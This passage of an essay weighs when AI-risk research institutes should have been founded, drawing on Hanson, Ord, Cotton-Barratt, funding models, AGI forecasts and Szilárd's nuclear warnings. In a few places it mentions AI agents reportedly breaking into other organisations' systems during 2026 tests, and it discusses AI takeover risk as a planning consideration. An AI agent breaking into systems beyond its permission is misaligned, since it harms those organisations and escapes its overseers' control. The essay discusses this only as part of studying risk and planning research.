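Ten people working for thirty years produce $30 \log 10$. If everyone waits twenty years, matching that output in the remaining ten requires $10 \log N = 30 \log 10$, so $N$ is 1,000. Starting late therefore takes 10,000 person-years instead of 300. If only total person-years mattered, as Hanson assumes, thirty people could do the same work in those ten years.

The formula is only a guess, and it doesn't fit every kind of problem. A further comment suggested that if the solution is a single breakthrough, and many small teams look for it independently, the chance of success should rise roughly in proportion to the number of teams. More funding could then make up for much of the lost time. The comment gave public-key encryption as an example of a breakthrough that a small team could make, and a moon landing as an example of a problem that needs a large one. Nobody in the exchange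 showed which kind of problem AI safety is.

Neither side had good evidence about when AGI would arrive either. Hanson asked for the best argument that it was coming soon enough to justify a lot of effort. Dai admitted he knew of no really good argument for AGI within the next few decades, and said that most people relied on intuition or on surveys of researchers. He quoted an interview with Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center. Christiano gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, a period that has not yet ended, and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them.

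*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* points out that smooth progress doesn't help if AGI takes $N$ years and safety research takes $N+5$. Hanson can accept this, because his objection is that no one can do the research before seeing the systems.

Hanson considerably weakened his case against the first institutes by conceding that a few people should already be tracking any problem society will eventually want to solve, so that they can tell everyone else when it gets close. FHI and the Singularity Institute were small in their early years, at about the level of effort he recommends. His real complaint is about what came later, when, as he put it in 2017, AI risk had become "something of an industry".

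By 2026 his argument no longer supports waiting, because researchers can study capable systems in detail, which is the condition he set. In 2022 he wrote that no current machine learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. It is harder to be so relaxed since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, although those break-ins were far from a coup. His argument now supports only the claim that work done before anyone could study such systems was mostly poor value.

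### Present harms and early rules

Ng also complained that fears of "evil killer AI" were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom", when the real problem was the loss of jobs. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest version of this complaint in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published in May 2023 in response to the laboratory heads' statement on extinction. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that extinction from AI isn't urgent.

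Lazar and colleagues put a dilemma to the signatories. If the signatories believe existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they believe the danger depends on another major scientific advance, which nobody can predict, then harms that AI is already causing should come first. Lazar and colleagues add that people who misuse AI will probably do serious damage well before any AI acts on its own. They also suspect that the regulations proposed by industry leaders would entrench those leaders' power.

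The dilemma leaves out the time needed to prepare, which can make the work urgent long before the danger is close. The authors answer that people can reduce present harms without waiting for an unpredictable discovery. But this argument is similar to Hanson's point that people need to see the system first, and it has weakened for the same reason.

It is also unclear how much early concern displaced work on present harms, since it did so only if the money or attention would otherwise have gone to that work. Tallinn supported CSER because he feared extinction, and there is little reason to think he would otherwise have funded work on biased hiring software. Crowding out is more plausible for legislators' time, because a parliament can debate only so many bills. The complaint is therefore stronger against public campaigns than against small research groups. Lazar and colleagues want institutions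 that reduce existing AI risks and leave society better placed to deal with new ones, so they are not asking for an end to precaution.

Hanson feared that if many people raised the alarm before the problem was acute, the public would learn to treat such warnings as scaremongering and would ignore them when they mattered. This was a reasonable fear, but policymakers and the public became more receptive to such warnings after ChatGPT appeared.

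Arvind Narayanan has since developed a broader position with Sayash Kapoor, another computer scientist at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and firms change how they work. A sudden advance in methods therefore needn't bring a sudden change in the economy.

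"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electric power, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. For AI, the paper cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It expects adoption to be slower still where mistakes are costly. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospitals looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in practice it relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide.

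Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic policies designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. This is the serious form of the objection to early rules, because lawmakers who act early know least about what they are regulating, which is one half of the Collingridge dilemma. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

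Their view has changed little in 2026. *At a glance*, the list of essays on their website, includes a May 2026 essay called *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, with a subtitle that urges readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". They also focus more on the medium-term future of AI now, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they announced a book on the subject for 2027.

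In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, oliviahelens suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong. A better objection is that the essay assumes the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, not while companies develop it. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were still being tested, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not have stopped them. Slow diffusion is still a good reason to expect gradual economic change, but it is less reassuring about accidents inside the laboratories.

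Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a top policy goal, and a research institute is one obvious way to reduce it. Someone could accept their whole case against drastic early rules and still think founding FHI in 2005 was sensible.

### How remote the danger looks now

When Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, his estimate was already far longer than the typical expert's. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Bostrom cited the results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in a 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, that people who once would have said advanced AI was many decades away were now calling ten or twenty years a long timeline.

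Two forecasts from 2026 give very different dates. In July, over 1,800 forecasters had answered each of the main questions about AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute published its latest figures in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

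| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Human-level machine intelligence | 2040 |
| 2019 | Hanson | Human-level AI | At least a century away |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI on a demanding definition | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
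| July 2026 | Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |

The experts' median date was 26 years away in 2014 and is 24 years away in 2026, but the institute used a stricter definition in 2026. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives this century, to which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by the median date suggests about a 40% chance by 2050, so their unconditional even-odds date would be later. However, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

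The Metaculus dates also need caution, because a forecast depends heavily on exactly what is being forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise another of the site's questions, which defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions. Forecasters gave that a 95% chance by 2040, but passing exams is a poor guide to whether a machine can do a professional's job. Hanson found a similar problem in surveys. When asked when most people would lose their jobs, AI researchers gave dates roughly twice as far away as when asked when computers could do almost everything.

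Even so, none of the 2026 medians is anywhere near Ng's range. There is still a weaker case that human-level AI is remote, based on doubt that current methods will produce it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, held a view close to Ng's when he ran AI research at Facebook. According to a comment on the forum post about Ng, LeCun thought that human-level AI wasn't near and that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet. In September 2026, he still called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* in the French outlet Alliancy. If he is right, human-level AI needs another breakthrough, and nobody can say when it will come, as Ng said of the last one.

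The forecasts allow a rough check on whether the institutes opened too soon. Suppose preparation takes 25 years, again an invented figure. If AGI arrives in 2050, the latest safe start was 2025, so the Singularity Institute opened 25 years early and CSER 13 years early. If it arrives in 2032, the latest safe start was 2007, so the Singularity Institute opened seven years early and CSER five years late.

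## The case for starting early, and which work should come first

How early an institute should open depends partly on what people can know and what they can still change at each stage of a technology's development. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a sentence quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow.

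Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

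Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where they would discover a mistake quickly and could undo it cheaply. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy advises people who know very little to pursue several different paths and make sure that some of them are easy to correct.

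The dilemma has turned out to be less severe than Collingridge thought. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares it with about forty years of experience, including nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of an uncontrollable technology. The 1986 Chernobyl accident killed roughly 35 people at the time and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. According to the article, nuclear risks were manageable because a few competent organisations ran the plants and could build in several layers of protection. Regulators have also coped well with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new factory still emits pollutants that chemists understand.

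They have found it harder to manage newly identified causes of harm and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. AI seems to be one of these harder cases, although a handful of companies make the most capable models, which should make supervising the models easier than supervising millions of cars.

A research institute avoids part of the dilemma because it doesn't impose rules on anyone. It tries to find out what the harm will be while change is still easy, and if it fails, little is lost by closing it. Collingridge would have doubted that an institute could learn this in time. Even if he was right, the founders could still do other work that doesn't depend on seeing the danger clearly.

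### Which work gains from waiting

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at FHI, described these kinds of work in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group with close ties to FHI. He asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it.

One effect, which Ord calls nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how to address it. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the biggest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. She could not be blamed for failing to foresee this, but by starting so early she had needlessly exposed herself to bad luck.

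So far this is close to Hanson's argument for saving resources until people can see the actual systems, but Ord disagrees with him about how much of the work that argument covers. Ord describes four effects that favor starting early.

Course setting means working out whether an effort is heading in the right direction, and changing direction if it isn't. Suppose a community is training specialists to deal with one risk when it should be training generalists. The longer it continues, the more people it trains in the wrong skills, so it is better to notice the mistake early.

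Self-improvement covers anything that permanently raises what a person or organisation can do and needs little upkeep. A degree is worth more at 22 than at 60 because the graduate has more years left to use it. Ord applies the same reasoning to organisations, and thinks it particularly important to reduce the risk that a young organisation or movement collapses.

Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can do far better, because some recruits will recruit others. Ord thinks that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred later hours. But this kind of growth slows once the people easiest to interest have joined, and growing too quickly can change a movement's values or make it more likely to fall apart.

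The last effect is serial depth, the number of steps that people have to take one after another. However many builders work on a skyscraper, they can't start the tenth storey until they finish the ninth. Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe requires six successive insights and each takes four years. Preparation would then take at least 24 years, no matter how much money is spent. Ord is least certain about this effect. The business examples he knows of involve a couple of years at most, and he can't say how far ahead deep research needs to begin.

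He also offers rough estimates, calling it "quite plausible" that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, and that labour spent now on growth or on finding a better direction produces ten times as much value. If both figures use the same baseline, an hour of recruiting today is worth a hundred hours of today's research.

Ord doesn't derive either number. His number for growth is consistent with the rest of his essay. Anything that grows by 10% a year becomes ten times as large in about 24 years, and he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, a range he based on Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts. His number for research is harder to check because it depends on how often early researchers choose the wrong problem.

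He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after that. Likewise, the best career advice might shift over time from building the movement to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, and then to specialist technical work.

Ord allowed exceptions for some early research. People may need to study a risk to find out whether it is credible and which parts of it matter. A field may also need published results before academics take it seriously, and once they do, they may contribute far more labour than the founders could. A movement that offers only abstract ideas for a long time will also struggle to raise money or keep its members. In each case, he says, the research is valuable because it helps with course setting, self-improvement or growth.

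These exceptions are broad enough that an institute could justify almost any project as a way of gaining credibility. A stricter test would be whether the project would still be worth doing if nobody ever used its results directly. A study of whether machines could plausibly escape human control passes this test, because a negative answer would save everyone else's time, while a detailed safety design for one imagined type of AI mostly fails it.

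### Only people working now can help if the danger comes soon

Ord's schedule works well if the danger arrives roughly when people expect it. If it comes much sooner, a movement that spent its first decade recruiting will have done little of the research it was recruiting for. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Ord's colleague Cotton-Barratt (2015) used this possibility to argue for doing more direct work early.

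He starts from the fact that many people will be able to work on a danger fifty years away, but only those already at work can do anything about one ten years away. An early danger will therefore get much less preparation. If each further unit of work achieves less than the one before, an extra unit helps most where the least work has been done.

How much more it helps depends on how fast the returns diminish. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem needs 100 units of work or 100,000, and every tenfold range in between seems equally likely. Going from 100 units to 1,000 then adds a one-in-three chance of solving it. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds the same chance but takes ten times as much extra work. In an article in a related series, Cotton-Barratt says the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. The value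 of one more unit of work is then proportional to $1/w$, where $w$ is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution.

Cotton-Barratt compares two versions of the AI safety problem. In one, people first face roughly human-level AI within twenty years of 2015, and in the other they face it between twenty and seventy years from then. He leaves out the possibility that it takes longer still, because current work would probably matter less in that case. Let $p$ be the probability of each version, $n$ the relevance of work done today (which is lower when nearsightedness is worse) and $v$ the value of one extra unit of work. Then

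$$\frac{v_{soon}}{v_{later}} = \frac{p_{soon}}{p_{later}} \times \frac{n_{soon}}{n_{later}} \times \frac{w_{later}}{w_{soon}}$$

He asked FHI researchers for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the soon version would therefore do about three times as much good directly, even though that version was much less likely.

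This model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is inaccurate. His second model makes the opposite assumption, that all work grows exponentially out of earlier work. An addition that raises the total by 1% today then keeps it 1% higher for good. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the total, so the arrival date stops mattering. What matters is how much work each version has received so far, because a unit is a larger share of a smaller pile. Writing $h$ for this past work,

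$$\frac{v_{soon}}{v_{later}} = \frac{p_{soon}}{p_{later}} \times \frac{h_{later}}{h_{soon}}$$

The median estimate of the second ratio was 3, which gives 0.66, so the later version is about 50% more valuable. This model leans towards the later version, partly because it assumes that growth never levels off. Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in different directions and thinks the truth lies between them.

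Combining the lowest answers to all three questions in the first model gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Only eight people answered one question and five answered the others, so the figure of 3.3 is weak evidence about the real world. Cotton-Barratt concludes from it only that neither version is several orders of magnitude more important than the other, and that the field should perhaps pay more attention to early arrival.

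The early version has become harder to dismiss since then. The median estimate of 0.22 implied an 18% chance that AI would arrive by 2035, assuming it arrived within seventy years. By July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was earlier than 2035.

Cotton-Barratt also expects people to neglect early arrival for a psychological reason. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance that AI comes soon. In most of the other 99% of cases, people will later think that the chance was practically nil and that anyone who prepared wasted their time. It is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards, even if it was a reasonable bet at the time. But he admits that if work on early arrival becomes too prominent and the threat doesn't appear on schedule, it may be harder to get attention for a later threat.

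### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be and what would cancel it. Suppose dangerous AI arrives in either 10 years, with probability 0.2, or 30 years, with probability 0.8. People will have done 100 units of safety work by year 10, or 10,000 units by year 30. If returns are logarithmic and work aimed at either case is equally relevant, the value of one extra unit is proportional to

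$$\frac{0.2}{100} = 0.002 \quad \text{(early case)} \qquad \frac{0.8}{10{,}000} = 0.00008 \quad \text{(late case)}$$

A unit aimed at the early case is worth 25 times as much, even though the late case is four times as likely. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Value of an early-case unit compared with a late-case unit |
|---|---|
| No change | 25 times |
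| Early arrival has a 1% chance instead of 20% | About equal |
| People do only 400 units of work by year 30 | Equal |
| Returns don't diminish at all | One quarter |
| Work attracts more work at a steady rate | One quarter |
| Any solution takes at least 1,000 units | Nothing |

The result doesn't depend much on the exact probability of early arrival, since the early case still wins at 2%. It depends much more on how quickly returns diminish. If the value of an extra unit falls in proportion to $w^{-a}$, the ratio is

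$$0.25 \times 100^{a}$$

Logarithmic returns mean that $a$ is 1. If $a$ is 0.5, the early case is better by only 2.5 to 1, and if $a$ is below about 0.3, the late case is better. Cotton-Barratt warns that the results of his models also depend heavily on his assumption of logarithmic returns.

The row about work attracting more work applies his second model. The total in the example rises a hundredfold between year 10 and year 30, or about 26% a year. If all of that growth comes from earlier work drawing people in, and both cases have received equal attention so far, a unit of work added today raises both totals by the same percentage. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities, which favour the late case by four to one.

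The last row matters because some problems require a minimum amount of work to solve. Another article from the Global Priorities Project describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. People facing the early case complete only 100 units, so one more unit from a small institute achieves nothing. This is a good reason to doubt the formula when the required work includes something with a known and large cost, such as building a secure data centre.

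The same numbers can be used to compare dates, which is closer to a founder's problem. A unit of work general enough to help in both cases is worth 0.00208 if it is done this year. If it is done in year 15, it can help only in the late case and is worth 0.00008, so waiting loses 96% of its value. Applying Ord's tenfold penalty for nearsightedness to everything done this year reduces the unit's value to 0.000208, which is still 2.6 times its value in year 15. The advantage of starting early comes from having the work done in time if the danger arrives early. It doesn't come from diminishing returns, which depend on how much work has already been done, whatever the date.

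### How fast a funder should spend

A donor faces a similar choice with money, which can grow in an investment account but can't reduce any risk while it stays there. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modelled this choice mathematically for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. Earlier studies of "patient" philanthropy had tended to favour investing now and spending more later.

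In the model, one funder controls all the money earmarked for AI risk by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers, and how much to save. Both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence fades faster and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with preparedness at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

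The funder tries to maximise the overall chance that AGI goes well,

$$U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\, p(t)\, e^{-dt}\, dt$$

where $p(t)$ is the probability density of AGI arriving at time $t$, and $Q(t)$ is the chance of success if it arrives then. The discount rate $d$ allows for other disasters that would make the preparations useless. Cook and Corlouer used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the best path over time, to work out the best spending schedule.

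A user can set around 40 inputs. Cook's guesses included starting funds of $4 billion, growing at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%, and a discount rate of 2%. In the model, doubling the spending on research in a given year speeds up the growth of research by a factor of only 1.23. Cook acknowledged that his guesses were rough, saying that he had spent at least five minutes on each and "sometimes no more".

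The best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030 depended on both the arrival date and the difficulty of the problem:

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% a year | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5% |

Cook and Corlouer put the actual spending rate at 3% a year at most, so they tentatively concluded that funders were spending too slowly. If the problem is hard, the best rate depends on how soon AGI arrives. A funder has to spend fast to have any chance if AGI is near, but does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve if AGI is far off.

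This result partly answers Hanson's preference for saving, because the best spending rates in the model are higher than what funders spent, even though savings earn a generous return. With median arrival in 2040 or 2050, a funder who earns 20% and spends 12% would still get richer, at least at first. With median arrival in 2030, the best rates are higher than the 20% return, so the fund would shrink. Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a final period of six months or a year in which the funder knows that AGI is coming. To their surprise, this raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. However, they had assumed that money buys very little extra research during such an emergency, which Hanson disputes.

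In a follow-up added in November 2022, Cook replaced the single guesses with ranges and looked for spending schedules that did well across many random combinations. His answer was more modest this time, with a best fixed rate of 4% to 6% a year, not far above what funders were already spending. He used few samples and called the results preliminary.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out safety research paid for by others. If governments and universities eventually do most of the work, it hardly matters when the funder spends. The model also treated savings as much safer than they were. Cook's $32.3 billion estimate of the movement's total wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the essay appeared. A donor who spends early at least gets trained people and finished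 research for the money.

Their second model is closer to Ord's division between kinds of work. In it, the funder has a growing stock of resources such as skills, people and trust, which can be used up on direct work that soon loses its value. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2040 or 2050, the funder should at first use no more than about 3% of this stock each year, and use it most heavily around the time AGI is likely to appear. Both models therefore imply that a funder should build lasting capacity early, and that work that soon loses its value can wait.

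### Whether early arrival offers more leverage

Cotton-Barratt's argument helped make a case for concentrating on early arrival. In January 2026, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* challenged a common version of that case. The paper was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Leverage here means how much good an effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time, regardless of how likely that time is. A planner has to multiply leverage by probability to decide what to work on.

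The note compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without human help: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. According to the note, early arrival is more neglected and brings a higher risk of AI takeover, but a later date gives people time to gather resources and understand the problem better. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Over the eight years between the first two dates, that growth would multiply its resources by two to six.

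Forethought also points out that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. It calculates the benefit of reducing takeover risk as

$$\text{reduction in takeover risk} \times \text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

To estimate the second term, the note multiplies the chances of avoiding several other failures, including a seizure of power by fewer than twenty people, a devastating war or pandemic, and leaders with bad values. Two contributors made separate estimates, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future. One gave 0.21 if AI arrives in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. (The factors behind the 0.14 multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 for the same years. Their estimates differed by a factor of between three and five, but both were highest for 2035.

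Both thought that very early arrival made it easier for a small group to seize power, and that late arrival gave authoritarian governments more influence. By their figures, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet that condition, so they should concentrate on scenarios where AI arrives early. Donors probably don't meet it, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in two years. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for AI more than ten years away, because the world is more likely to survive long enough to benefit if AI arrives later.

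The numbers are weak evidence, and the contributors say they could easily have given a different ranking on another day. The distinction between people and money is more convincing because it rests on how long each takes to become useful. By the same reasoning, a new institute may be ready too late. If one were announced in January 2026 and took 29 months to bring in its first researchers, as CSER may have done, they would arrive in June 2028, after the earliest of the three dates. Experienced people who want to prepare for 2027 would do better to join an existing organisation.

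### Planning for three years or a hundred

Ord returned to the question of timing in March 2026, twelve years after his first essay, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should be confident of a narrow range of dates. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

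According to Ord, even forecasters known for expecting AI soon give wide ranges of dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then, and his 80% interval ends after 2050.

Ord takes this uncertainty as a reason to prepare for many possible dates at once. He compares an official who picks a convenient date within the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also thinks it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible. Governments and academics should therefore do more to guard against early arrival. People who already work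 on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake, betting on early arrival when they should only be insuring against it.

Ord's case for longer projects rests on the later dates in his range. He lists actions that take years to produce results, including founding an organisation, starting a research field and training students. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for that risk.

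Ord supports this with his own experience. In 2009, he and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. This shows how much an organisation can grow in 17 years, but Ord chose a successful example, and other founders' organisations have failed.

His view of direct work has also changed since 2014. He now says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected today than they will be later, which makes direct work on them more valuable now. In some cases, he adds, this matters more than the chance that the work finishes too late. That is much closer to Cotton-Barratt's view than to his own earlier suggestion that early research might be worth less than a tenth as much as later research. The two essays are consistent, because a danger that was probably decades away in 2014 may now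 be close and easier to see.

In his longer scenarios, the leading companies, governments and technical methods may all be different by 2035, so an institute designed around today's laboratories may have little to offer. People who spent years warning of imminent danger may also have lost credibility.

### Choosing a date and a first task

Ord's forecast makes it possible to put a rough price on delay. Suppose an institute takes five years to become useful. If it opens now, there is about an 80% chance that it will be useful before transformative AI arrives. If the founders wait seven years, it becomes useful around 2038, Ord's median date, and the chance falls to 50%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the institute at least 1.6 times as valuable, because

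$$\frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6$$

This understates the harm of waiting. An institute that starts late misses the futures in which the risk arrives early. Few other people will have worked on the risk by then, so by Cotton-Barratt's reasoning, an extra unit of work matters most in those futures.

Whether it is worth waiting to start an institute depends on what the institute would do. If nearsightedness reduces the value of early research by nine tenths, seven more years of information could easily make a narrow research programme 1.6 times as good. Founders therefore have a good reason to wait if the only work they can think of is solving a specific technical problem that nobody understands yet. The extra information would help much less if the institute would spend its first years training people, raising funds and finding out which dangers are real, so founders who plan to build this kind of general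 capacity mostly have no good reason to wait.

Growth alone can't determine when to start, because it always favours an earlier date. An institute founded in 1965 would have had 47 more years to grow than one founded in 2012, and at 10% a year it would have become 88 times as large. That figure isn't credible, since Ord's remark that movements struggle when their subject stays abstract for too long suggests that the 1965 institute would have stalled or closed long before reaching that size. The earliest sensible date is probably when there is enough concrete work to keep able people interested, even if that work won't solve the problem.

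Course setting should come before growth, although Ord recommends both for the early years. In the Singularity Institute's early years, a few people thinking about whether the plan was right were more useful than a large staff carrying it out would have been. If the institute had recruited hundreds of people before Yudkowsky changed his mind in 2002, they would have been working towards what it later came to regard as the main danger.

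After that, the founders' choice between capacity building and direct work depends on how much time they expect to have and who else is working on the problem. In 2005, when hardly anyone studied AI risk and most forecasts put advanced AI far in the future, an institute could reasonably put most of its effort into people and reputation while doing a little research in case the forecasts were wrong. In 2026, a new institute has less time to train its own experts and can study capable systems directly, so it should put a much larger share of its effort into direct work from the start.

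Founders can also follow Collingridge's advice when designing the institute. FHI's broad remit let it turn to AI around 2010 without abandoning its original purpose, which would have been harder for an institute devoted to a single forecast. But Croy would point out that staff who stay ready to change subject may never understand any one danger well enough to reduce it.

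## Nuclear weapons: Szilárd's warnings and the institutions that came after the bomb

For more than five years, Leó Szilárd was the only physicist working steadily on nuclear chain reactions and their consequences, according to Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history of the attempt to keep fission research quiet. *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) dates his idea of a chain reaction to September 1933, five years before the discovery of fission and twelve before Hiroshima.

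People often cite Szilárd as evidence that someone can foresee a dangerous technology and act in time. In a 72-page case study for MIRI in 2015, Katja Grace examined whether this story is true and whether it holds lessons for advanced AI. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews, one with Wellerstein. Szilárd's predictions held up well. He foresaw that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. But his actions had much less effect than the usual story suggests.

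### A secret patent

Szilárd's 1934 patent depended on a nuclear reaction that began with one neutron and released more than one, so that each reaction could set off others. He knew of no such reaction. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd imagined something like artificial radioactivity, in which an atom absorbs a neutron and then gives off one or two more. The patent also relied on clusters of two or four neutrons that nobody had observed.

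Grace couldn't establish whether Szilárd wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention. Wellerstein thinks he wanted the attention, because a secret weapons patent had to pass through officials who would examine it closely and might pay for research. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that Szilárd gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936, after learning that it could stay secret only if a government office owned it.

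Szilárd's patent did not lead British officials to pay for research, and it could not stop other people from reaching the same idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1934. After news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility within about a week.

### The campaign for secrecy

Szilárd first proposed secrecy in 1935, more than three years before physicists had much to keep secret. He suggested that they share results in the dangerous area of research only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting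 to make money from his patents, and considered secrecy contrary to science.

Fission gave Szilárd a real candidate for a chain reaction. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split in two and release more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each fission causes two more, the eightieth round splits about $2^{80}$ nuclei, or $10^{24}$, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. The reaction dies out if each fission causes, on average, fewer than one more. Whether a chain reaction was possible therefore depended largely on how many neutrons each fission released, which a good laboratory could measure.

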